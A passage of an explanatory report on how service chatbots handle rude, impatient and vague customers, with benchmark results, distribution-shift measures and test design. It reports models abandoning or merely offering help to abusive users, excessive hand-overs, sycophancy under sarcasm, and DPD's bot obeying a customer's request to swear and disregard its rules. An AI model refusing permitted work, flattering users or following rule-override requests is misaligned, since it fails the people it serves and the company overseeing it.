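| DAMD | 57.6% | 52.5% | 8.3% |
| UBAR | 68.3% | 61.7% | 9.0% |
| MinTL | 62.2% | 54.9% | 10.2% |
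| PPTOD | 66.1% | 52.3% | 15.8% |

The combined score averages the success rate with the share of conversations in which the system offered a suitable place or train, then adds BLEU, which measures how closely the system's wording matches a reference reply. The success rate is easier to interpret, and it fell by 5 to 14 percentage points. PPTOD had the best combined score with polite customers (93.1, against 92.0 for UBAR) but did much worse than UBAR with rude ones (78.4 against 83.7). A company that chose between the two on polite test data would have picked PPTOD, even though UBAR would have been the better choice for its complaints line.

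Human evaluators also checked 50 of the conversations in both versions. UBAR's success rate fell from 80% to 70% and PPTOD's from 78% to 64%, though in a sample this small those drops amount to five and seven conversations. Someone skimming the transcripts for tone would have missed most of this decline, because the evaluators rated the replies almost equally appropriate and human-like in both versions. Those ratings fell from 4.43 to 4.38 out of 5 for UBAR and from 4.45 to 4.41 for PPTOD.

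In one conversation the original customer wrote "Pick me up from the hotel." The rude version was "From the hotel. Where else? Don't waste my time, OK?" Its first three words contain everything the system needed, but UBAR replied, "You are welcome. Enjoy your stay. Goodbye." None of the other five systems booked the taxi either. One asked the customer to restate the request and another apologised for not knowing. Perhaps customers in MultiWOZ usually say "OK" when they are finishing, which would explain UBAR's goodbye.

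Hu and colleagues sorted the rude conversations into five equal groups by politeness, and PPTOD's performance fell most in the second-rudest group, not the rudest. They compared an example from each of these two groups. In the rudest, the customer used words like "idiot" and "clown" in almost every message but also stated plainly where the train should go, and PPTOD got some of the answers right. In the other, the customer was sharp rather than abusive and complained about missing details instead of asking for them, and PPTOD didn't supply them.

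Two examples aren't enough to explain a pattern, but other results are consistent with them. PPTOD's performance fell more when the rewritten messages were longer, and it fell most when the rewrite was least similar in meaning to the original. An insult attached to a clear request seems to do less harm than a request in unfamiliar words, so counting swear words is a poor way to predict whether the bot will fail. Some of the least similar rewrites may also have lost information, in which case tone doesn't account for all of the drop.

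These systems are now of historical interest because they were far smaller than current models and were trained on much less rude text. The test also used fixed transcripts, so the customer's next message was the same whatever the system replied, whereas real customers get angrier when a bot fails them.

### Impatience, digressions and unfinished messages

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, tested bots on customers who react. They used a user simulator, a program that plays the customer, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. It could play a cooperative customer or any of four difficult ones:

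- an impatient customer, who gets angry at failures and delays
- a digressive customer, who brings up unrelated topics and complains if the bot ignores them
- a customer who sends very short messages or ones cut off halfway
- a customer who asks for something the bot has no tool for, such as a window seat when the booking system has no seat option

The impatient customer starts out civil. Each time the bot reports a failure, or still hasn't finished after receiving all the details, the customer becomes more likely to insult it, make a threat (of legal action, for example) or demand that it hurry up. After the first outburst, the customer stays cynical. The researchers checked that each simulated customer had given all the information the task required, and reran any conversation that failed the check, so missing information is unlikely to explain much of the losses.

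Five models attempted 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ and 157 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, four times each. An attempt counted as a success only if the final database matched the correct one exactly.

| Success rate (%) | MultiWOZ: cooperative | Impatient | Digressive | τ-bench: cooperative | Impatient | Digressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 | 90.7 | 89.3 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 39.5 |
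| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 | 26.7 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8 | 69.4 | 57.3 | 41.4 | 37.6 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3 | 41.0 | 27.2 | 27.9 | 24.8 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 47.5 | 49.4 | 21.8 | 17.8 | 14.7 |

Impatience lowered most models' scores on MultiWOZ, with losses ranging from 2.0 points for GPT-4.1-mini to 15.1 for Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4.1-nano's small gain is within chance. Digressions usually did more harm. Averaged over the models and both benchmarks, they cut success by 29.1% relative to cooperative customers, compared with 17.7% for unfinished messages, 12.3% for unavailable services and 10.6% for impatience. These averages give a lot of weight to weak models, which can lose half of a small score. Still, they suggest that a customer who chats pleasantly about holiday plans can be harder for a bot than one who insults it.

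Angry customers rarely have only one bad habit, and habits in combination can hurt a bot's performance more than the sum of their separate effects. With GPT-4.1-mini on MultiWOZ, impatience alone lowered performance by 2.0 points and unfinished messages alone by 4.5, but the two together lowered it by 12.6. On τ-bench, the separate losses were 0.4 and 0.1 points, and the joint loss was 7.4. A bot that passes a separate test for each habit may still fail when a customer combines them.

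### Apologies and hand-overs

Shim and colleagues attribute much of the damage from impatience to apologies. On MultiWOZ, impatient customers raised the share of apologies in Llama's replies from 16% to 35%, and in Qwen3-30B's from 3% to 25%. Each conversation was limited to 30 steps, each a round of reasoning followed by a tool call or a reply. An apology uses up a step without advancing the task, and the delay can provoke another outburst, which leads to another apology. The share of Llama's conversations that ran out of steps without success rose from 22% to 35%, an increase nearly as large as the drop in its success rate.

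This can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1-nano apologised as much as Llama but lost nothing on MultiWOZ. When the researchers raised the limit to 50 steps for two of the models, Qwen3-30B still succeeded with 47.8% of cooperative customers and 41.0% of impatient ones, almost the same gap as before. The rerun did not include Llama, which the explanation fits best.

In real conversations, too, hostile messages are more common after apologies. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed 777,453 English conversations from 2023, taken from public sites where people try out language models. A hostile message followed 3.16% of apologies and 1.66% of other replies. Much of this gap is because people who are already hostile receive more apologies. After adjusting for earlier hostility and several other factors, the odds of a hostile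 message were still 25% higher after an apology, or 64% higher when a separate moderation classifier was used to identify hostility. More than half of the genuine apologies in a checked sample offered no fix, so people may have been reacting more to the unsolved problem than to the apology, but these data can't separate the two.

Zeng and colleagues also found that insults and threats become more common as conversations go on. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, the share of user messages that their word-based detector flagged as affective hostility, a category that includes both, rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. Only 30% of the messages it flagged as insults were really aimed at the model, so the increase is more reliable than the percentages themselves. For a service bot, this means that some abusive customers were polite a few minutes earlier.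 The bot's own failures can move a conversation away from the training distribution, even if the people contacting the company haven't changed.

Many real bots can transfer a customer to a person. Shim and colleagues removed this option from their main tests because models used it too often. In an earlier trial of 60 τ-bench tasks with four attempts at each, GPT-4.1-mini transferred 17 of 240 cooperative customers (7%) and 87 of 240 impatient ones (36%). A transfer is the correct solution to only 8 of τ-bench's 165 tasks. If a company's bot behaved like this, impatient customers would create five times as much work for its staff as the same number of cooperative ones, and a success rate that left out transferred conversations would not show it.

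### Small models trained only on cooperative customers

The models in the main tests had no special training for the tasks. A company that wants a cheap bot may instead fine-tune a small model on its own conversations, which is closer to the parcel company's situation. Shim and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on successful MultiWOZ conversations with cooperative simulated customers. Before the training, most of the models' success rates were below 4%. Afterwards, they succeeded with more than 90% of cooperative customers.

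The gains with difficult customers were smaller. Qwen2.5-3B succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative customers, 85.1% of impatient ones, 83.1% of digressive ones, 73.0% of those who sent unfinished messages and 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. Training on cooperative customers did not make the model worse with the others, because it could do almost nothing before training. But the model still had weaknesses. When customers asked for an unavailable service, for instance, it looked up instructions it had already loaded 1.86 times per conversation, compared with 0.07 times with cooperative customers. Adding difficult customers to the training data narrowed most of these gaps.

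This is the most direct evidence here for the failure in the parcel example, and impatience caused one of the smaller losses. Qwen2.5-3B lost 6.5 points to impatience, far fewer than the 25 points in the invented parcel example. However, this simulated customer always gave the bot the information it needed.

### Anger, impatience and vagueness

A customer can be angry and still explain the problem clearly. *ECom-Bench* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from the customer conversations of a business selling home appliances and furniture, tested anger separately from impatience and vagueness, which often come with it. OpenAI's GPT-4o served as the bot, and another language model, Qwen-Max, played a customer who was calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague. The experiment covered all eight combinations on 20 tasks.

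| Emotion | Patience | Style | Success rate | Success in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | High | Clear | 58.3% | 30% |
| Angry | High | Clear | 55.0% | 30% |
| Calm | Low | Clear | 48.1% | 20% |
| Calm | High | Vague | 45.0% | 20% |
| Angry | Low | Clear | 46.6% | 25% |
| Angry | High | Vague | 45.0% | 30% |
| Calm | Low | Vague | 45.0% | 20% |
| Angry | Low | Vague | 40.0% | 10% |

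Anger alone lowered the success rate by 3.3 points, impatience alone by 10.2 and vagueness alone by 13.3. For each trait, the table has four pairs of rows that differ only in that trait, and the average loss over those pairs was about 2.5 points for anger, 6 for impatience and 8 for vagueness.

Impatience and vagueness do more damage, according to Wang and colleagues, because they leave the bot without information it needs. An impatient customer leaves before the bot has collected all the details, and a vague one doesn't supply the product names and other keywords that the bot's tools require. Impatience did more harm in this study than it did to most models in the experiments by Shim and colleagues, possibly because the impatient customers in those experiments always gave the details eventually. Wang and colleagues say that anger causes a different problem, because it can lead a bot to make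 up an answer instead of calling a tool.

The experiment was small, though. If each task ran three times, as the scores suggest, the 3.3-point drop for anger amounts to two conversations out of 60. On the stricter measure, which required success in all three attempts, angry customers did no worse on average than calm ones. The researchers also chose the 20 tasks for their sensitivity to the customer's personality, so the losses would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of tasks. The experiment is stronger evidence that vagueness matters than that anger has no effect.

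"Abusive" may therefore be the wrong label for the customers who give the parcel company's bot trouble. The bot can use the message "Where is order 4471, you useless machine" because it includes a clear question and an order number, while "still nothing, typical" has neither, even though it contains no insult.

### Tests on models from 2026

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at long tasks. Tests of service bots built on 2026 models are only beginning to include difficult customers.

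*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested bots on 580 tasks in ten kinds of service, from airlines to banking. The simulated customers had one of 22 emotions, such as exasperation, dread or relief, and varied in politeness, urgency and trust. Customers who became too dissatisfied could leave, in which case the bot failed the task. GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had the best result. It succeeded in 78.6% of attempts but completed only 66.5% of tasks on all three attempts. This shows that even strong open models are unreliable with emotional customers, but the totals include pleasant emotions, so they don't isolate the effect of anger.

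The results also depended heavily on which model played the customer. GLM-5.3 scored 66.5% when GLM-5.2 played the customer and 31.7% when an older Qwen model did. That gap is larger than any loss from impatience or anger in the earlier experiments. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also documents differences between simulated customers and real people on τ-bench. Success rates with simulated customers are therefore more useful for comparing bots under one simulator than for predicting how they will perform on a real complaints line.

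*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) had recent models build support bots from a company's documents and then tested the bots on simulated customers with 14 kinds of behaviour. The behaviours changed how and when customers gave information but not the information itself. Across 15,571 conversations, customers who corrected themselves caused severe failures in every model. In most of the failures, the bot already had the company rule it needed but mishandled the conversation. This agrees with the older results, in which how customers gave information mattered at least as much as their temper.

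Newer models can also fail abusive customers by declining to continue, even when they understand them. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in July 2026. Each model had 48 conversations, half in English and half in Chinese. Each conversation began with a harmless request, such as help with code or a plan, and escalated over five messages through frustration and insults to sustained abuse. Three other language models labelled the replies, and people checked a sample of the labels. The table gives the results for the final reply.

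| Model | Ended the conversation outright | Still offered help | Did work on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 52% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 100% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 31% | 13% |

Both Claude models always offered to continue helping, but did some of the work in only about one in six final replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended half of its conversations, typically with a short line saying it would leave. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 usually objected to the tone and carried on with the task.

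A reply that only offers help later does nothing for a customer with a missing parcel, so a company should count such replies as failures. The figures may not apply directly to a service bot, because Guey and colleagues tested the models without the kind of instructions a company would write. A rule such as "keep working on the customer's request" might change the results a lot. The labels also record only whether a reply contained relevant work, not whether the work was correct. The final abusive message may have left some models with little to work on.

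In the study, no model ended a conversation in the first three turns. Only four replies did so in the fourth turn, against 62 in the fifth, so a test with a single rude message would have missed the behaviour. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also handled the same abuse very differently. A company that moved its bot from one to the other could change how it treats abusive customers even if the customers stayed the same.

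### Flattery and distress

Hostility can also change what a bot says if it continues the conversation. *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior* (Jagannathan and Mirchandani, 2026), a study published by Google, tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 on coding tasks worded in several tones. Neutral requests got the most correct answers, averaging 5.88 out of 10. Sarcasm lowered correctness by 9.0%, or about half a point, and raised sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, by 82.5%. Threats lowered correctness by only 1.5% but made the models 52.9% more defensive.

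Sarcasm did more harm than threats, which fits the finding that sharp remarks caused more problems for PPTOD than open abuse. But polite requests also lowered correctness, by 4.7%, and raised sycophancy by 36.4%, so hostility alone doesn't explain the effect. The large percentages for sycophancy and defensiveness are relative changes, so the absolute changes could be small if the starting levels were low. A service bot would be sycophantic in a similar way if it agreed that a sarcastic customer was owed a refund the rules don't allow, but we can't tell from coding tasks how often that would happen.

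In some models, repeated criticism produces text that resembles distress. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks, many of them impossible number puzzles, and kept rejecting the answers. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 10 for expressions of frustration or despair. More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, reached a score of at least 5. One of its replies included "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", and others became incoherent text in capitals. Google's Gemini models also produced self-critical replies, but these did not become incoherent. The rate was below 1% for every other model family, including Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen.

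The eight-turn conversations used neutral rejections rather than insults, and Gemma's average score still rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. A customer who keeps politely replying that the answer is wrong could therefore set off the same behaviour as an abusive one. A service bot that can't find a parcel is in a similar position to a model given an unsolvable puzzle, since no answer it gives will satisfy the customer.

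Soligo and colleagues traced the difference between models to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo (an open research model) produced similar amounts of distressed text. The training raised the amount in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. Reassuring prompts helped Gemma only partly, and 10.5% of its replies in three-turn conversations still scored 5 or above. Further training on 280 pairs of calm and distressed answers worked much better, cutting the share of such replies from 35% to 0.3% across the evaluations without lowering scores on mathematics and reasoning tests. A company's own fine-tuning could also have the opposite effect. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary-looking training sets that made small models answer criticism with repetitive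 apologies.

### DPD's swearing chatbot

Probably the best-known case of a service bot going wrong with a frustrated customer happened at the parcel company DPD in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was looking for a missing parcel, and DPD's chatbot could neither find it nor give him a number to call. He then started playing with the bot, asking for a joke and a poem about a useless chatbot, and telling it to swear and disregard its rules. The bot swore and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. After his screenshots spread on social media, DPD said an error had occurred following a system update, and it switched off the AI part of the chat.

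Beauchamp provoked the swearing on purpose, and the bot interpreted his request correctly and followed it. This is compatible with DPD's explanation, because an update could have removed whatever had kept the bot from following such instructions. If so, the change was in the model rather than the customers, which is the opposite of the parcel company's problem with its complaints line. A request to swear is probably out of distribution for a parcel bot, but one man's experiment is no evidence that DPD's customers as a group had changed.

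The case is therefore better described as a deliberate provocation that a faulty update may have allowed to succeed than as an example of distributional shift. DPD could have checked its explanation by sending Beauchamp's messages to the pre-update version of the bot. The less famous part of the conversation, in which the bot couldn't find a parcel and offered no way to reach a person, is closer to what most customers experience.

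## Comparing the customers in the training data with those expected

Before running any tests, a company can compare the people whose messages trained its bot with the people who will use it. Someone reads a sample of messages from each group and lists the kinds that the new customers will send but that are missing from the training data.

### Rare messages and missing ones

A company can correct for messages that are rare in its data by using importance weights. The weight of a kind of message $k$ is

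$$w(k) = \frac{Q(k)}{P(k)},$$

its share in deployment divided by its share in training. Abusive messages make up 2% of the parcel company's training data and 30% of the messages on its complaints line, so their weight is 15. Civil messages have a weight of 70/98, or 0.71. If the company goes back to its held-out test and counts every abusive message 15 times and every civil one 0.71 times, it gets an accuracy of 87.5%. That is the figure for the complaints line, and the company can work it out before the line opens.

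Weighting makes the estimate less precise. A held-out set of 10,000 messages contains about 200 abusive ones, which make up 30% of the result after weighting. The margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.65 for 10,000 messages from the complaints line.

Weighting fails completely for a kind of message that never occurs in training. $P(k)$ is then zero, so the weight is undefined. There are also no old results to count more heavily, so the company has to collect or write new messages. Whether a kind is rare or absent depends partly on how finely the company sorts its messages. Its data may contain 200 abusive messages but none about a customs charge. It makes sense to sort by the traits that hurt performance most in the experiments on difficult customers, such as vagueness and unfinished messages, and not only by rudeness.

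### Training on chats with human staff

Fulei Zhang and Zhou Yu of Amazon point out in *Mind the Gap* that developers typically build service bots from old chats between customers and human staff. They checked whether customers write to a chatbot the way they write to staff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, scored customers' messages from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and the table compares the average scores.

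| Quality | Messages to human agents, relative to messages to chatbots | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | +14.5% | below 0.001 |
| Grammar | +5.3% | below 0.001 |
| Variety of vocabulary | +1.4% | 0.04 |
| Informativeness | −0.5% | 0.54 |
| Clarity | −0.5% | 0.40 |
| Strength of emotion | −0.9% | 0.26 |

A bot trained on the agents' chats therefore encounters a distributional shift on its first day, even if the customers are the same people. The 14.5% is a difference in average score, not in the share of customers who are polite. Zhang and Yu published only relative figures, but because the scale stops at 5, the difference can't be more than about 0.6 points.

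This shift also looks fairly mild. Customers gave chatbots as much information as they gave people, and in the experiments on difficult customers, missing information usually did more harm than tone. Zhang and Yu tested their models only on messages to chatbots, so we can't tell how much the change of style lowered accuracy. Adding a wider range of styles to the training data raised accuracy by 2.9%, which suggests that the change had lowered it at least a little.

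The two sets of chats can differ in subject as well as style. Astvansh (2025), in *Insights from Customers' Chats with Bots and Human Agents*, analysed 478,781 chats with an American shoe retailer from 2020 and 2021. About 71% involved only a basic bot, 20% passed from the bot to a person, and 8% involved only a person. Shipping and payment were among the main topics of the human agents' messages but not of the bot's. Astvansh concludes that customers prefer a person for detailed or sensitive questions, though the retailer may instead have given its bot little to say about shipping and payment. Either way, the agents' chats are a poor guide to the mix of requests a bot will get. They also include the cases the bot couldn't handle, which are unlikely to be typical.

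A company without suitable chats may generate training conversations with a user simulator, which can leave ordinary customers out of the data. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), the simulated users were always polite, while the human users were neutral 95.15% of the time, polite 4.71% and impolite 0.14%. Training data like the simulated conversations would contain no neutral messages, and weighting the data could not add them.

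### How common abuse is in real logs

The company also needs some idea of how its future customers will write. Published rates of abuse are a starting point, but they vary a lot.

In *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) asked annotators to label messages that people had sent to three bots. Only CarbonBot, which tried to sell carbon offsets for flights on Facebook Messenger, had a practical task. Of the labels on its users' messages, 6.7% were abusive, including those for remarks the annotators considered only mildly offensive. The rates for the other two, a social chatbot (27.2%) and a version of the 1960s therapist program ELIZA (21.2%), don't reflect how often users were abusive, because the researchers deliberately included many conversations with offensive keywords. Across all three bots, 92% of the abuse was aimed at the bot itself and about 40% was sexual harassment.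 A company that expects abuse to be swearing about late parcels could easily overlook sexual harassment when listing the kinds of messages customers might send.

A much newer log has less open hostility. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's general-purpose chatbot. A language model classified the users' tone as blunt in 81.5% of conversations, neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and deferential in 0.4%. Anthropic had first removed the fewer than 5% of conversations that broke its usage policies. Some of those may have been abusive, so the true share of rude conversations could be higher.

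Zeng and colleagues report almost the same rate for their 2023 conversations, 0.90% of user messages, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. About half of what they count is pressure on the model to break its rules or produce sexual content, not insults or threats. Their figure also covers only messages their detectors flagged. One of the researchers read 29 unflagged messages and found 4 missed cases. If those 29 were typical, the true rate would be many times higher.

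In the same data, the share of conversations in which the user harassed the model ranged from 0.54% to 7.21% across 24 models. Most of this variation was present in users' first messages, before the model had replied, so it came mainly from who chose each model and what they wanted from it. A complaints line also attracts particular kinds of users, so a harassment rate taken from another service could be wrong by a factor of ten.

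Running a toxicity filter over old chats is a poor way to estimate how often users abuse the model. Zeng and colleagues checked messages that a moderation classifier had flagged as harassment or hate but their own word-based detector had not. Only 8.1% were directed at the model, and most of the rest asked it to write something toxic. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, read 500 highly toxic conversations from the same collection and also found that users had mostly requested or provoked the toxic content.

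None of these logs comes from a complaints line, so they are not enough to confirm or rule out the parcel company's figure of 30%. The company could get a better estimate by reading 300 recent chats with the staff who handle complaints now. If 30% of the chats were abusive, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. Based on the Amazon results, customers may be somewhat less polite to the bot than to those staff.

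For most companies, though, bluntness is probably a bigger change than abuse. Only 6% of the Claude.ai conversations were polite or deferential, while nearly all the customers' messages in MultiWOZ were polite. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) sorted 30 people by how they wrote to a cooking assistant. Sixteen were "hyper-efficient" and often wrote just "next", seven were polite, one was extremely polite, and six asked a lot of questions with moderate courtesy. These categories don't match those of Shao and colleagues, and 30 people is a small sample, but in both studies most users were terse. A bot that relied on "please" and "thanks" would have trouble with many ordinary customers as well as abusive ones. Schneider and colleagues found that people used both words more after their first message, so an intent classifier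 that reads only the opening message tends to get the least courteous part of the conversation.

### Measuring the difference between groups

Reading messages can show what has changed but not how much the change matters. Seegmiller and Preum tried to measure both the difference between groups and its effect on a model's answers.

They started with 479,000 English opening messages from WildChat, each with the reply from an OpenAI model, and divided them in three ways:

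- by time, into 12 periods of equal size, which they call months
- by user group, into eight combinations of start date and messages per day
- by place, into nine regions, such as California, Paris and Tokyo

Each setting paired training data from one part with test messages from another. Of the 192 settings, 64 were for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for places. Together they used 27 training sets. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each set, which produced 81 models.

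Every model then answered 100 test messages in each of its settings. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data that matched the test messages, and picked the better answer or declared a tie. If the test messages came from late, frequent users, for example, the oracle was fine-tuned on other messages by such users. GPT-4o made 57,600 comparisons in total.

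To measure how different the messages were, Seegmiller and Preum relied mainly on MAUVE. It turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and sorts the embeddings into clusters. Each set of messages then becomes a list of shares, one for each cluster. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two lists, MAUVE compares each with mixtures of both, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, for values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Every mixture gives one point on a curve,

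$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\right),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two lists of shares are identical and grows as they differ, and $c$ is a scaling constant. The score is the area under the curve. It is 1 if the two sets fill the clusters in the same proportions and close to 0 if they hardly share any clusters.

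The Δ-score also uses embeddings. It is the chance that a random new message is more typical of the training set than a random message from that set, so 0.5 means no shift and lower values mean more shift. BLEU, which measured the wording of replies in the experiment with rude customers, here measures how many short word sequences the new messages share with the training set.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a model trained on $P$ and a new text of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it is

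$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right).$$

A model that gave every token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Higher values mean more surprising text.

| Sets compared | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Perplexity | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.0086 | | |
| User groups | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.0075 | 87% | 2% |
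| Periods | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.0100 | 44% | 37% |
| Places | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.0186 | 88% | 1% |

MAUVE, the Δ-score and BLEU all rank the four rows in the same order. Perplexity rated user groups as slightly more alike than random samples, but the difference is well within its variation across settings. (The perplexity formula can't produce a value below 1, so the published figures must be on another scale.) Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the base models had processed so much text in pretraining that they could predict both groups' messages well.

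Another reason may be that perplexity measures how predictable a message is, and a message can be unusual for a company but still predictable. For example, the insult "you useless machine" may never occur in the parcel company's training data, but the phrase is common enough that a pretrained model would predict it easily. A company that used perplexity to look for new kinds of customer could therefore miss the abusive ones.

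### Interpreting the loss rates

Averaged over all settings, the models lost 73% of their comparisons with the oracle. Like the 87% for user groups, this is a loss rate, not a fall in accuracy, and even equally good models often lose to each other. Given the number of ties in the time settings, two equally good models would each have lost about 41% of those comparisons, so the actual 44% represents only a slight disadvantage.

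The much higher rate for user groups is harder to explain, because they scored as more alike on MAUVE than the periods did. The way Seegmiller and Preum built the time settings probably explains much of the difference. In one of them, the model learned from months 0 to 3, the oracle learned from months 0 to 7, and the test messages came from month 7. Since the months are equal in size, half of the oracle's training messages came from the same four months as the other model's, and only about an eighth came from month 7. In the user-group settings, all of the oracle's training messages came from the target group and none came from the other model's group. The oracle therefore had a much bigger advantage with user groups than with periods.

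One pair of places offers a rough check, because the oracles for places also shared no training data with their opponents. Messages from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for periods. Models trained on the Tokyo messages and tested on the Californian ones lost 77% of the time. That is much closer to the 87% for user groups than to the 44% for periods, as one would expect if overlapping training data had kept the figure for periods low. But this is only one pair, and the training sets for places were half the size of the others. Rerunning the time settings with an oracle trained only on the target month would be a proper test.

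Overlap doesn't explain why the loss rates are so high. Losing 87% of comparisons and winning 2% is very one-sided for two copies of the same model, each tuned on 10,000 messages from the same service. The loss rate was almost the same for places, which differed far more by MAUVE. Within the time settings, losses tended to grow as the periods moved further apart and their messages became less alike. Training on the wrong group seems to make answers worse, but these results don't give a company a sound basis for converting a MAUVE score into an expected number of errors.

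WildChat's users are also atypical. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. They found that WildChat overrepresents heavy users and contains many near-identical prompts that appear to come from scripts. Seegmiller and Preum also noticed templates among their high-volume users, so some of the difference between their groups may be between scripts and people. They used a version of WildChat without its toxic conversations, so their results don't provide direct evidence about abusive users.

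In the Copilot data, the average conversation changed about three times as much over six months across the whole population as it did for individual users. People mostly kept their habits, and newcomers who wrote differently from earlier users caused most of the change. If service customers behave the same way, a company should expect shift to come mostly from new customers. Its old chats would be a good guide to its existing customers but a much poorer one to the people who arrive when it opens a new line.

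### An audit for the parcel bot

A single score such as MAUVE doesn't identify the messages missing from the training data. To find out what had changed, Seegmiller and Preum ranked messages by how typical they were of the training data. They then read 90 pairs, each with a very typical training message and a very atypical new one. The parcel company could rank its complaints chats in the same way, read the least typical ones first and group them by type.

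The table shows a possible result for 10,000 training messages. The numbers are invented, but they keep the earlier totals of 2% abusive messages in training and 30% on the complaints line. Weighting alone isn't enough, because the 20 messages that are both abusive and vague would have to represent a tenth of the complaints line. One more error among them would lower the estimated accuracy by half a percentage point.

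| Kind of message | In training | Expected on complaints line | Weight | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and clear | 7,000 | 13% | 0.19 | Reweight |
| Blunt but clear | 2,500 | 40% | 1.6 | Reweight |
| Civil but vague ("still nothing") | 300 | 15% | 5 | Reweight and collect more |
| Abusive but clear | 180 | 20% | 11 | Reweight and collect more |
| Abusive and vague | 20 | 10% | 50 | Collect more before relying on any estimate |
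| Sarcastic thanks after a failed delivery | 0 | 2% | Undefined | Collect or write new examples |

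## Testing a bot on difficult customers before release

Once a company knows what kinds of messages its new customers will send, it can test the bot on them before those customers arrive. The basic design, which researchers used with rude and impatient customers, keeps the task the same and changes only the customer's manner.

### The same task with different customers

The parcel company could start with 50 real tasks, such as refunding a parcel that never arrived. For each task, it would write down what the customer knows and wants, and what the database should contain at the end. It would then pick customer types, preferably from its audit, and have every type attempt every task, starting from the same records.

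Each combination needs several conversations, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a testing framework from PayPal, uses pass^k, the chance that a bot succeeds in all $k$ attempts at a task. Over three attempts, a bot with a 64% chance of success on every task would score only 26% ($0.64^3$), while a bot that always completes 64% of the tasks and always fails the rest would still score 64%. The company would probably prefer the second bot, because staff could handle the tasks it always fails.

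The company should report the success rate for each type of customer as well as the average. In the table, the shares come from the audit and the success rates are invented.

| Type of customer | Share of complaints line | Success rate in test |
|---|---|---|
| Polite and clear | 13% | 90% |
| Blunt but clear | 40% | 88% |
| Civil but vague | 15% | 60% |
| Abusive but clear | 20% | 84% |
| Abusive and vague | 10% | 45% |
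| Sarcastic after a failed delivery | 2% | 50% |
| Average, weighted by share | | 78% |

The bot fails more than half of the customers who are both abusive and vague, even though its average of 78% might look good enough for release. The average also depends on how each customer type is weighted. If the company ran equal numbers of conversations with each type and pooled them, the average would be 69.5%.

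### How user simulators work

Testing six types of customer on 50 tasks, with four attempts at each, takes 1,200 conversations, and the company would have to repeat them for every new version of the bot. Hiring people to do this is expensive, so most developers use a user simulator.

The simulator is usually a language model given a written instruction. One τ-bench task, for example, describes a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If there is no suitable keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The simulator writes the opening message, the bot replies or calls a tool, and they take turns until the simulator sends a stop signal. A program then compares the final database with the correct one.

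Customers played by a model tend to be easy to deal with. Most of these models were trained as helpful assistants, and they stay polite and cooperative in the role. They are also given the whole task in writing, so they can supply every detail at once, whereas a real customer may have to look for the order number.

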